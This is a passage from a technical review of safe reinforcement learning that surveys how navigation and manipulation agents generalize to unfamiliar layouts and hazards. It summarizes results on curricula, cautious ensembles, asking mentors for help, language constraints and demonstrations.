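In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how the variety of training courses affects a simulated wheeled robot. The robot had to use a laser scanner to drive 10 m through a tight obstacle course without touching anything. They trained policies on 5, 10, 50, 100 or 250 courses, chosen at random and not ordered by difficulty, then tested each policy on the same 50 unseen courses.

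Success on the unseen courses rose from 43% with 5 training courses to 74% with 250. With 50, it was 65%, compared with about 80% on the training courses. With 250, Xu and colleagues put the remaining gap between training and unseen courses at about 5 percentage points. The robot then failed on about one in five familiar courses too, so most failures were no longer due to unfamiliar layouts. Every course was solvable on its own, so the policy had trouble learning so many at once, which more variety would not necessarily fix.

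Adding a safety constraint helped as much as training on five times as many courses. With 50 training courses, a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier on collisions succeeded on 74% of unseen courses, against 65% for the plain policy, although both succeeded about 80% of the time in training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the constraint acts as regularization, discouraging solutions that fit the training courses too closely. A wider safety margin would also explain the result, since a robot that keeps its distance can misjudge an unfamiliar gap slightly without colliding. They did not report how much clearance the robot kept from obstacles.

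Success rates don't separate crashes from timeouts, but the length of the failed runs sets a minimum for how many were crashes. A run failed if it ended in a collision or reached 80 seconds. The plain policy's failed runs lasted 8.0 seconds on average, so at most a tenth of them were timeouts, and at least 31% of all its runs ended in collisions. The constrained policy failed in only 26% of its runs, so it must have crashed less often.

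The advantage of variety was clearer in trials on a real robot. The robot made three attempts with each policy in each of three places, including a 30 m route much longer than the training courses.

| Training | Success on unseen simulated courses | Successful real-world runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 courses | 65% | 2 of 9 |
| 50 courses, with safety constraint | 74% | 6 of 9 |
| 250 courses | 74% | 9 of 9 |

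Nine runs are too few to rank the last two policies confidently, but two policies that score the same in simulation may have learned rules that don't work equally well elsewhere.

The number of layouts is also a crude measure of variety, since even a thousand open rooms give a robot no practice with doorways. In *Robot Navigation in Constrained Pedestrian Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a policy trained on several simple layouts succeeded in 95% of runs across three unseen layouts, the most complex of which combined corridors, doors, obstacles and intersections. Other policies also trained on several layouts did less well. The paper attributes the difference to whether training included the relevant shapes.

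### Learning a new layout by hitting things

The agents described so far needed a rule that already worked when they entered a new layout. In-context reinforcement learning instead aims to train an agent to find out where the hazards are. Like the policy of Kwon and colleagues, the agent has fixed weights but takes its own history as input, so its behaviour can improve from one episode to the next.

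Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent to respect a cost budget. Their simplest test is a 9 × 9 grid with, for example, 25 obstacles. The agent knows its own position but can see neither the obstacles nor the goal. It pays a cost of 1 whenever it steps on an obstacle and earns a reward only at the goal. Training works like this:

1. The algorithm draws a random layout and a random budget, and the agent plays 50 episodes of up to 30 steps on that layout.
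2. At each step, the network receives the history of positions, actions, rewards and costs, including those from earlier episodes. It also receives the remaining budget, which falls with every collision.
3. The algorithm adjusts the weights to increase total reward over all the episodes and to reduce cost in those that went over budget. It sets the penalty weight according to the worst episode, so cheap episodes can't make up for an expensive one.

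As in Kwon and colleagues' navigation tests, obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre, where the agent starts, in training and mostly near the edges in testing. A cell at distance *d* from the centre received an obstacle with probability proportional to $e^{-\alpha d}$ in training and $e^{\alpha d}$ in testing, with α = 0.5. A cell four steps out was about a seventh as likely as the centre to receive an obstacle in training, and about seven times as likely in testing.

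Moeini and colleagues prove that the training and test distributions separate completely as α grows without limit. At α = 0.5 they still overlap, since any cell can hold an obstacle in either. Layouts that were rare in training are therefore common in the test, which makes it harder than a test on new layouts drawn from the training distribution but easier than one on layouts that could never have occurred in training.

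The agent earned more reward and incurred less cost as its history grew, in the grid and in continuous versions with a simulated point robot and car. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget. A competing method that learns to imitate the training logs of a safe algorithm also adapted in the grid, but more slowly. With the simulated robots, its reward improved but its cost did not fall. Two methods that update their weights during testing did not learn to behave safely.

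The agent has learned how to explore and use what it finds. A memorized route can't explain this kind of improvement, because a fixed route would do equally well in every episode. The agent also did better when its network received a longer history, as expected if it relies on remembered collisions.

The drawback is that the agent has to hit obstacles to learn where they are. The tests allowed 1 to 10 collisions per episode in the grid, and a cost of 10 to 50 with the simulated robots. A limit of 10 allows up to 500 collisions over 50 episodes. It is also loose, since an agent wandering evenly over a grid with 25 obstacles would hit them about nine times in 30 steps. A limit of 1 is much stricter, but the agent got less reward under it. The highest cost of any episode closely followed the limit, so the agent used the collisions it was allowed.

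This approach suits a cleaning robot that can bump gently into furniture, as long as the furniture doesn't move between attempts. It wouldn't work around lava or a staircase, where the robot couldn't try again after its first mistake.

### Moving the obstacles around a robot arm

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies safe reinforcement learning to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its test suite, SafeLIBERO, gives a simulated arm household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and adds an obstacle. At Level I, the obstacle is close to the object the arm has to pick up. At Level II, it is further away but in the arm's path. The policies trained only on Level I.

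The SafeDojo method improves an existing policy without practice in the real world or an ordinary simulator. A video model predicts the outcome of each of 16 candidate action sequences. One classifier scores progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of hitting the obstacle at each step. The training algorithm then favours sequences that score higher on progress minus predicted contact, with contact weighted by a Lagrange multiplier.

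The table compares SafeDojo with its starting policy, which was trained to imitate collision-free demonstrations, and with SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method that doesn't use a video model. "Safe success" means completing the task without touching the obstacle. The collision-free figures are averages of the published results for the 16 tasks.

| Measure | Level | Starting policy | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
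|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | I | 52.1% | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Task success | II | 52.1% | 56.5% | 57.0% |
| Safe success | I | 39.0% | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Safe success | II | 43.4% | 49.5% | 49.6% |
| Collision-free episodes | I | 63.9% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Collision-free episodes | II | 70.6% | 75.9% | 73.8% |

SafeDojo's advantage in safe success over the starting policy shrank from 14.3 points to 6.2 on the new layouts in Level II, while SafeVLA's stayed at about 6. SafeDojo's own safe success fell by less than four points, even though Level II seems to be easier to complete safely. The starting policy's safe success rose by more than four points there, and all six comparison methods improved.

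More than half of SafeDojo's gain in safe success was therefore specific to the training layouts. At Level II, it leads SafeVLA by 0.12 points, which is a single episode if each task had 50 episodes, as the figures suggest. One of the 16 tasks differs between the levels, but leaving it out gives a similar result. SafeDojo's advantage over the starting policy then falls from 15.5 points to 5.9, and SafeVLA's from 7.2 to 6.0.

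A likely reason is that SafeDojo was trained only with obstacles near the object to be grasped, so it learned more about careful grasping than careful carrying. The contact classifier may also be less accurate for obstacles in the middle of a path. *SafeDojo* doesn't test either explanation. On real robot arms, the method did much better than competing methods, with safe success in 35 of 50 trials against 18 for SafeVLA, but those trials didn't compare different obstacle layouts.

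### Telling a route from a rule

The most direct way to find out what a policy has learned is to change one thing at a time in a level it already solves. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the start and the goal never move during training. A policy that memorized its path gets stuck when the start moves. A policy that learned to go to a particular place still gets there from a new start, but it also goes there when the goal has moved elsewhere. A policy that learned the task reaches the goal after either change.

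Moving hazards works in the same way. The table shows what three kinds of policy would do if each relied purely on one rule.

| Change to a familiar level | Follows a memorized route | Avoids the places where lava used to be | Recognizes and avoids lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start moves, lava stays | Gets lost, perhaps in the lava | Stays safe | Stays safe |
| Lava moves onto the usual route | Walks into it | Walks into it | Goes round it |
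| Lava disappears | Takes the old detour | Takes the old detour | Takes the direct route |

Removing the lava is an especially easy test because nothing can go wrong, and a policy that still takes the detour may have memorized its route. If the test moves the lava instead, it has to move it far enough, because a policy that merely keeps a wide margin will survive a shift of one cell, like the one in the lava world of Leike and colleagues. Moving a harmless object the same distance provides a useful control. If the policy fails just as often then, the unfamiliar picture is confusing it, and the failures are little evidence about how it handles lava.

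A low value estimate for lava is weak evidence that an agent's policy will avoid lava in a new place, because the policy may not follow the estimates. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, whereas a policy that followed the critic's values would have stopped there.

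## Kinds of hazard the agent never met

An agent can learn to avoid lava wherever it appears without learning anything about acid. Training on more layouts may not help when the kind of hazard is new. The remedy depends on whether the agent fails to recognize the hazard, fails to predict its effects, or has no way of knowing that it is harmful.

### New appearance, new behaviour and unmarked harm

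A familiar danger can have a *new appearance*. For example, a robot that has learned to stop for walls might come to a metal gate. Hitting the gate is harmful for the same reason as hitting a wall, so the robot only has to recognize that the gate is solid.

A familiar object can also show *new behaviour*. A pillar that always stood still starts to roll, or a road that used to have good grip turns icy. The agent already avoids collisions, but now it has to predict the new motion correctly. ClearNav's drones, for example, collided much more often when obstacles moved.

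The hardest case is an *unmarked harm*, a danger that no cost or reward in training reflected. Suppose a robot trains in rooms without vases. One possible cost function penalizes hitting furniture, and another penalizes both hitting furniture and breaking vases. Both give the same values at every step of training, so the algorithm produces the same policy whichever one the designer intended. With perfect vision and a perfect model of physics, the robot could recognize a vase and predict how it would shatter, but it would not have learned that breaking it is bad.

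Trial and error could supply the missing information, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem with two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell from its experience which is which. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The agent needs outside knowledge, such as a written rule, a demonstration or a mentor's answer. Failing that, it needs to be cautious by default and to have at least one action it already knows is safe.

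Real hazards often combine these cases. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, give the example of a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. Snow changes how the road looks and reduces the tyres' grip. An agent may also guess that a new object is dangerous because it resembles a known hazard, so whether a hazard counts as a new appearance or an unmarked harm depends on how well the agent generalizes.

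### A robot that stopped for cars but not for bicycles

In a test on a real robot, a policy recognised hazards unevenly. In *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis*, Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron (2025) trained the policy to correct a reckless driver's joystick commands to Upkie, a two-wheeled balancing robot that used a single colour camera in this study. The reward at each step is 1 minus the size of the correction, and a collision brings a penalty of 100, so the policy should intervene only when necessary.

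All training took place in a photorealistic reconstruction of one room. A separate network first learned to estimate distances from images of 128 × 128 pixels, compressing each image into 32 numbers. The policy received those numbers along with the robot's speed and the driver's command. It had no memory of earlier images.

Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron then moved a sofa to the middle of the real room and held the joystick fully forward. They made ten runs from each of five starting positions. The robot avoided the sofa in half of the 50 runs, with success rates of 90%, 60%, 60%, 40% and 0% from the first to the fifth position. In the failures from the first four positions, it typically turned until the sofa was out of view and then clipped it, as one might expect of a policy without memory. From the fifth position it drove straight on, although the sofa was in view at the start. The sofa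 had been part of the training scene, so these failures involved a familiar object in a new place.

Outdoors, the robot consistently stopped for walls and parked cars, even though the training room contained no cars, but it kept driving towards bicycles and grill gates. Tordjman--Levavasseur and Caron suggest that it either failed to perceive thin or partly transparent structures or made the wrong decision about them. They give no counts for the outdoor trials, so the failure rate for each kind of obstacle is unknown.

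The distance estimates are the more obvious possible cause. The camera sees open ground between the bars of a gate, and 32 numbers can hold little detail about thin bars. A robot doesn't need to know what a car is to stop for one, as long as it can tell that something large is close. Comparing the estimated distances at the gate with the true ones would show whether the vision network failed to detect the gate or the policy failed to respond to it. Either way, the problem is that these hazards look new, and adding images of gates and bicycles to the training data might fix it.

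### Uncertainty about which environment this is

Generalization theory explains why an agent may need to be cautious even when it has learned its training levels perfectly. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, imagine a robotic zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map from its training zoos perfectly, so reading the map is the best policy there. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better.

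The map contains all the information the robot needs, and the difficulty is that limited training leaves several ways of reading maps equally plausible. Ghosh and colleagues represent this as a probability distribution over environments *M*, given the training data *D*. At the start of each test episode, it is as if chance had drawn one environment from this distribution without telling the agent which. They call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process, one in which the agent can't see the full state, and "epistemic" means that the hidden part comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge. The quantity to maximize is

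$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π in environment *M*. If the prior beliefs behind the distribution are right, this equals the policy's expected return at test time.

Suppose a delivery robot finds an unfamiliar liquid on the floor and estimates a 10% chance that the liquid would destroy it. The robot can drive through the liquid or take a detour.

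| Action | Liquid is harmless | Liquid is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Take the detour | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If every liquid in training was harmless, driving through was always better by 3, so the algorithm would have trained the robot not to take detours. A robot that plans only for the most likely environment also drives through, since the liquid is probably harmless. If it also accounts for the less likely environment, the detour is better unless the chance of harm is below 3/110, or about 2.7%.

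Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. Suppose a robot can take a detour or one of two short corridors, and it knows that exactly one corridor contains a harmful liquid, but not which. The safe corridor has a value of 10 and the detour 7, so the detour would never be optimal if the robot knew which corridor was safe. But choosing a corridor at random has an expected value of −45, so the detour is the better choice.

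The theory doesn't include a source for the 10%. Training data without harmful liquids can't provide it, and an agent whose prior beliefs rule out such liquids will confidently drive through them. The epistemic POMDP therefore makes the problem of unmarked harm precise but doesn't solve it.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. With 200 training levels, it scored higher than PPO on unseen levels of three video games and about the same on a fourth. With only 50 training levels of a maze game, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

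LEEP aims at high average reward, though, and could be dangerous around unknown hazards. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, then rescales. If three policies always take the detour and the fourth always drives through the liquid, the combined policy drives through half the time. Keeping such options open makes sense when mistakes do little harm. In another of Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to keep guessing what a picture of clothing showed until it was right. An agent trained in the standard way repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely, and one that eliminated wrong guesses did better, but a robot can't use elimination if its first wrong guess destroys it.

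### Planning for the worst predictions

Mohammedalamen and colleagues put more weight on bad possibilities. Their method trains 2,000 neural networks to predict reward from the same experience, each with a different random start. The networks agree in familiar situations but may disagree in new ones. The algorithm then builds a policy for the new situation in repeated rounds:

1. It draws *N* of the networks.
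2. It calculates how well the current policy would do according to each one.
3. It adjusts the policy to do better according to the *k* networks with the worst predictions.

The policy plans for the worst of 20 predictions when *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, and for the average when *k* = *N*.

In the first test, the agent saw handwritten digits and had eleven actions. Ten of them named a digit and earned 1 if correct. The eleventh represented asking for help and always earned 0.25. Nobody told the agent that this action was safe, but since its reward never varied, the networks learned to make similar estimates of it. Mohammedalamen and colleagues then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters, for which it had never received a reward. The table gives the share of pictures on which it asked for help.

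| Policy | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a single network | 2% | 1% |
| Worst of 20, one plan for all pictures | 29% | 6% |
| Worst of 20, separate plan for each picture | 89% | 68% |

Making a separate plan for each picture works much better because the algorithm then chooses the network that is most pessimistic about that picture. If one plan has to cover thousands of pictures, the algorithm chooses the network with the worst prediction on average, which may still be optimistic about a particular boot. Many of the letters on which the agent didn't ask for help look like digits, such as *o* and *s*.

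How much this caution hurt performance depended on the task. In the first test, the most cautious policy asked for help on only about 2% of ordinary digits. In a harder version, the stakes differed between digits and help was only sometimes available. When help was available, the most cautious policy named 84.1% of familiar digits correctly, compared with 99.3% for the policy that planned for the average. It asked for help on 10.4% of them, despite its ample experience with digits. Even when help was unavailable, it named only 88.5% correctly, presumably because it sometimes chose a wrong answer with low stakes.

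Agents also needed a lot of experience to learn caution. In a version with slightly noisy rewards, agents trained on 1% of the digit images did not become more cautious when the algorithm gave more weight to bad predictions. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that the networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help reliably earns a reward. Agents with little training, which need caution most, may therefore lack it.

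Their last test was a driving game with a two-lane road and a ditch on either side. The car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost points equal to twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but could also appear on the road during testing. The policy that planned for the average nearly always drove at full speed. More cautious policies drove more slowly, hit fewer obstacles, and hit them at lower speeds.

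This is a limited test of unmarked harm, because obstacles in the ditches already carried a penalty in training. Some of the networks extended that penalty to obstacles on the road, and the cautious policies gave weight to those predictions. If obstacles had been harmless everywhere in training, nothing would have led the networks to predict a penalty, and any caution would have depended on the networks disagreeing by chance. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly how the new environment responds to its actions, so it can't handle unfamiliar responses, such as those caused by ice.

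### Asking a mentor before acting

A mentor can give an agent information it has no way to infer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how much of this help an agent needs. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor.

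The main assumption, called local generalization, is that advice carries over between similar situations. If μ(*x*, *a*) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *x*, and π^m(*x*) is the mentor's action there, then

$$\left|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for some constant *L*. Following the mentor's advice for situation *x′* in situation *x* adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between them.

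Even being able to ask a mentor for help isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections, where advice about one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of steps gets no advice about most sections and has to guess in them. In the worst case, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

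The result becomes positive if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes are recoverable. The algorithm keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and queries the mentor at random steps to find out which candidates match the mentor's policy. It also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how serious each mistake can be. As the run gets longer, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor, and the share of steps that require a query approaches zero.

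That can take an extremely long time. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the guaranteed upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks for help falls roughly as $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$ over *T* steps. With one number, halving this limit takes 64 times as many steps. With ten numbers, it takes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, times as many. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent may need much less help, but the guarantee is weak for a robot with a camera because each image takes many numbers to describe.

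The 2025 work by Plaut and colleagues extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments where some actions are irreversible and the agent may never see the same state twice. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while its questions to the mentor become rare. The average reward lost per step falls slowly. When ten numbers describe each situation, the bound implies that halving this loss takes about four million times as many steps.

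Both guarantees depend on a mentor who is always available, answers before the agent acts, and is almost always safe. They also depend on dangerous situations looking different from safe ones. If acid looks almost exactly like water, *L* has to be very large, so a small distance no longer means a small risk.

### Agents that ask too late

The distance check requires a detector that can detect when a situation is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several detectors on the CoinRun agent that runs to the right and ignores the coin. The agent played 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the detector flagged a situation as unfamiliar, a second agent trained on such levels chose the action.

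The simplest detectors triggered a request for help when the agent was uncertain which action to take. This was better than never requesting help, but most requests came when the agent reached the wall at the far right, after it had passed the coin. If the misplaced object had been a hazard, help would usually have come too late.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector that learned what ordinary training scenes look like. One version used the image, and another used the latent representation, which is the activity in a late layer of the agent's network. The latent version worked better than the image version, but only about as well as asking for help equally often at random moments. Asking at random clearly beat the detectors based on uncertainty about actions, probably because it brought help earlier in the level.

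The detectors' thresholds also produce false alarms. A detector set to react to the most uncertain 20% of training steps will necessarily trigger requests for help on 20% of ordinary steps. On the changed levels, the action-based detectors triggered requests at almost the same rate as in training, though a large increase was not expected because most moments in a changed level are ordinary. More seriously, even the latent detector's requests did not correlate with the coin's appearance in the middle of a level.

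To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies to decide when to ask, this time directly on the changed levels. The policy given the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's latent representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, because it had learned to ask near ledges instead. The agent's network had apparently discarded information about the coin, which it never needed during training.

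The same thing could happen with hazards. A robot that trains among harmless vases doesn't need to represent them, so a detector that reads its latent representation may miss them when they become dangerous. A detector that reads the image avoids this problem, but Trinh and colleagues suggest that theirs did worse because a coin takes up so few pixels.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, found that the difficulty also arises outside CoinRun. They compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert, across 19 environments that differed from training. The score included a penalty for every step under the expert's control. No method was consistently best, and all scored well below a policy trained directly on the test conditions.

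A designer also has to choose among such methods before seeing the new environment. Danesh and colleagues did this by simulating the handover in the training environment, with a deliberately undertrained agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This worked well for choosing a method, and they attribute the remaining gap to the simplicity of the rules for when to ask the expert.

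### Stating the danger in words

If someone already knows about a danger, they can tell the agent in advance. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) built HazardWorld, a set of tasks for this purpose. In its grid version, an agent collects objects on a map with lava, water and grass. Each episode comes with a sentence, written by a person, that may limit how often the agent can step on lava, set a minimum distance from water, or forbid water once the agent has walked on grass.

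The agent has two parts. An interpreter reads the sentence, marks the forbidden cells in view and predicts how many violations are allowed. A policy network then uses this information to choose actions. Because the parts are separate, the agent can learn a new task while keeping what it learned about the rules.

The evaluation used new sentences and maps, and the reward for one object changed from 3 to −3. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as existing methods and had up to 1.8 times fewer violations, although Yang and colleagues consider the tasks far from solved. The underlying constraints came from the same set as in training. The test therefore shows that an agent can learn from a new sentence which familiar terrain to avoid, but it doesn't show that a sentence would be enough for it to avoid acid if it has only met lava, water and grass.

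Language models trained on large amounts of text might help, since they bring knowledge from outside the agent's training environment. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, use one model to shorten a written safety rule and another to turn both the rule and a description of the scene into lists of numbers. The method records a violation if the two lists are similar enough, and the agent trains on these predicted costs, so nobody has to program a cost function.

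Lou and colleagues point out that a designer who writes a cost function by hand must know every harmful object in the environment. A shield that checks actions against known hazard definitions has the same limitation. Their method requires less programming, but a person still has to know about a danger and mention it. The scene descriptions also come from fixed templates, so an object the templates have no words for can't match any rule.

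### Learning from people who avoid the danger

People often avoid dangers that they would find hard to list. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a method that learns from such behaviour. The agent receives the task reward but no cost signal. It also receives 40 demonstrations in which a person steered the robot with a keyboard and incurred no cost.

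The method makes the agent cautious by default and uses demonstrations to define what counts as safe. During training, a separate network estimates how much each state resembles the demonstrated ones. The agent learns from the task reward in familiar states but receives a penalty instead in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar states, the method also discourages the agent from valuing an action more highly than the action demonstrated in the closest matching state.

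The table compares SafeQIL with SAC, the algorithm it is based on, which ignored safety here.

| Task | SafeQIL reward | SafeQIL cost | SAC reward | SAC cost | Human reward, at zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, Goal | 5.3 | 34 | 27.5 | 49 | 11.4 |
| Point robot, Circle | 27.1 | 29 | 58.8 | 392 | 24.3 |
| Car robot, Button | −3.8 | 70 | 19.5 | 299 | 14.1 |
| Car robot, Push | −0.6 | 57 | 1.5 | 245 | 7.5 |

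SafeQIL was safer than SAC on every task, but it gave up much of the reward. On the Goal task, its cost was 30% lower than SAC's and its reward was 81% lower. Its average cost was above the usual limit of 25 on all four tasks. On three of the tasks, the human earned more reward than SafeQIL without any violations, so the algorithm learned much less than it could have from the demonstrations. The results are uncertain because they come from three training runs per task, and the cost on the Button task had a standard deviation of 73.

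Papadopoulos and Vouros tested each agent on the task it had trained on, so the results don't show how it would react to a new kind of hazard. The network that recognizes unfamiliar states is used only to train the policy, not to check its actions afterwards. Demonstrations also don't show whether a person stayed away from a place because it was dangerous or because they had no reason to go there. Forty demonstrations leave many harmless places unvisited, and penalizing the agent for entering them may explain part of the lost reward.

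## Training that moves from easy hazards to hard ones

A designer who expects an agent to work among many hazards can train it among many from the start, or use a curriculum, which begins with easier tasks and raises the difficulty as the agent learns. An agent that has trained with ten hazards, then twenty, then thirty may have learned to be careful in general, or only how to handle those three levels. To find out, researchers would have to test it with more hazards, say sixty, but the main safety benchmarks score it on the hardest level it trained on.

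### Why agents struggle when they start among dense hazards

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built on the video game Doom, in which an agent sees only a first-person image. In the task Remedy Rush, the agent earns reward by picking up items that restore health and incurs a cost for each harmful item it touches. From level 1 to level 3, harmful items increase from 40 to 80 and health vials decrease from 30 to 10. From level 2 onwards, the lights go out at intervals.

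PPOCost, one of the algorithms tested, subtracts cost from reward. At level 1, it earned a reward of 28.2 at a cost of 6.75. When it was trained from scratch at level 2 or level 3, both figures were close to zero, so the agent had frozen. This is probably because an untrained agent moves almost at random, and at the higher levels it runs into so many penalties that it learns to avoid all items before it learns to steer towards the good ones.

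Starting on an easy level lets the agent learn to earn reward before the hazards get harder. That should speed up learning, but it gives no particular reason to expect more careful behaviour at hazard densities higher than those in the last stage.

### Fixed stages in a video game

The simplest curriculum moves through fixed stages. In HASARD, it works like this:

1. The agent trains at level 1 for 100 million steps.
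2. It keeps its network weights and trains at level 2 for another 100 million.
3. It does the same at level 3, where the researchers then score it.

Tomilin and colleagues compared this with 300 million steps at level 3 alone. Both agents used PPOPID, a version of PPO that uses Stooke and colleagues' more responsive Lagrange multiplier. The comparison covered Remedy Rush and Collateral Damage, where the agent stands still and must fire rockets at moving targets without killing neutral figures nearby. The last row below comes from the paper's main benchmark results, where PPOPID trained longer at level 3.

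| Training | Remedy Rush reward | Remedy Rush cost | Collateral Damage reward | Collateral Damage cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 only, 300 million steps | 6.65 | 3.89 | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Curriculum, 300 million steps | 18.82 | 4.90 | 15.32 | 5.22 |
| Level 3 only, 500 million steps | 13.51 | 5.14 | 14.51 | 4.97 |

With the same number of training steps, the curriculum nearly tripled the reward in Remedy Rush and raised it by a third in Collateral Damage, but neither gain was in safety. The safety cost rose in Remedy Rush, probably because the agent trained only at level 3 was too cautious to use its whole budget. But the curriculum agent earned more than twice as much reward per unit of cost, so it was more skilful as well as less cautious.

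The last row suggests that the curriculum helped partly by speeding up learning. With 500 million steps, direct training almost caught up in Collateral Damage, but the curriculum agent was still well ahead in Remedy Rush. Tomilin and colleagues chose these two tasks because PPOPID's scores differed greatly between levels, which made them promising cases for a curriculum. The gains may be smaller in other tasks.

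### Safety when agents train separately at each level

Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms from scratch at each level of eight tasks in CRAX, the simulated-robot benchmark. The table shows the share of tasks in which the trained agent's average cost was below the limit of 25.

| Algorithm | How it handles cost | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 25% | 12% | 0% |
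| PPOCost | Subtracts it from reward at a fixed weight | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 38% | 25% | 12% |
| CRPO | Reduces cost when over the limit, otherwise raises reward | 75% | 62% | 38% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 62% | 75% | 75% |
| FOCOPS | Keeps each policy update small and within the limit | 75% | 88% | 88% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, with added damping | 100% | 50% | 88% |
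| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% |

PPOCost, which uses a fixed penalty, did much worse as the levels got harder, like the fixed multiplier that Tetteh and Fleming tested at different hazard densities. Most algorithms that could raise the penalty kept their costs near or below the limit. PPOPID's success rate dropped to 50%, but its costs in the four tasks it failed were only slightly over the limit, between 25.2 and 26.5.

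PPOLag's perfect record at levels 2 and 3 came partly from excess caution. In Point Goal, CRAX's version of the Goal task, PPOLag's reward fell from 34.3 at level 1 to 7.0 at level 3. P3O earned 56.0 at level 3 and also stayed within the limit, so safety didn't require giving up that much reward. In a task where a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, PPOLag's reward at level 3 was zero.

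As in Ji and colleagues' benchmark results, each agent was tested at the level it trained on, so these figures don't show whether caution learned at level 1 would carry over to level 3.

### What a curriculum added in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues then tried two ways of preparing an agent for level 3. The first, a curriculum, divided the training steps equally among the three levels. The second, which they call safety transfer, trained ordinary PPO at level 3 for half the steps, ignoring cost, and then used its weights to start a constrained algorithm. The third column of the table gives PPO's average cost when trained at each level, which measures how much danger an agent meets if nothing discourages it.

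| Task | Change from level 1 to 2 to 3 | PPO's cost at each level | Curriculum | Safety transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 12, then 16, then 20 hazards | 100, 97, 193 | No gain | No gain |
| Reacher Reach | 4, then 7, then 10 hazards | 85, 74, 106 | Gain for all methods except PPOPID | All methods except FOCOPS exceeded the limit |
| Walker Pathway | Gaps of up to 6 m, then 4 m, then 2 m between hazards | 15, 22, 37 | Gain | Gain |
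| Humanoid Height | Height limit of 1.30 m, then 1.15 m, then 1.00 m | 20, 52, 54 | Gain | No gain |

Reacher Reach is the task that comes closest to testing hazard density alone. A two-jointed arm has to reach a target without crossing flat hazards, and the levels differ mainly in the number of hazards. The curriculum helped most algorithms on this task, which is decent evidence that practice among few hazards makes it easier to learn to work among more.

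In Point Goal, the mix of hazards changed too. Level 1 has 12 zones that the robot can drive through. Level 2 has 8 of these zones and adds 8 solid obstacles, and level 3 has 12 zones and 8 solid obstacles. The robot got no practice with solid obstacles in the first stage, which may be one reason the curriculum didn't help.

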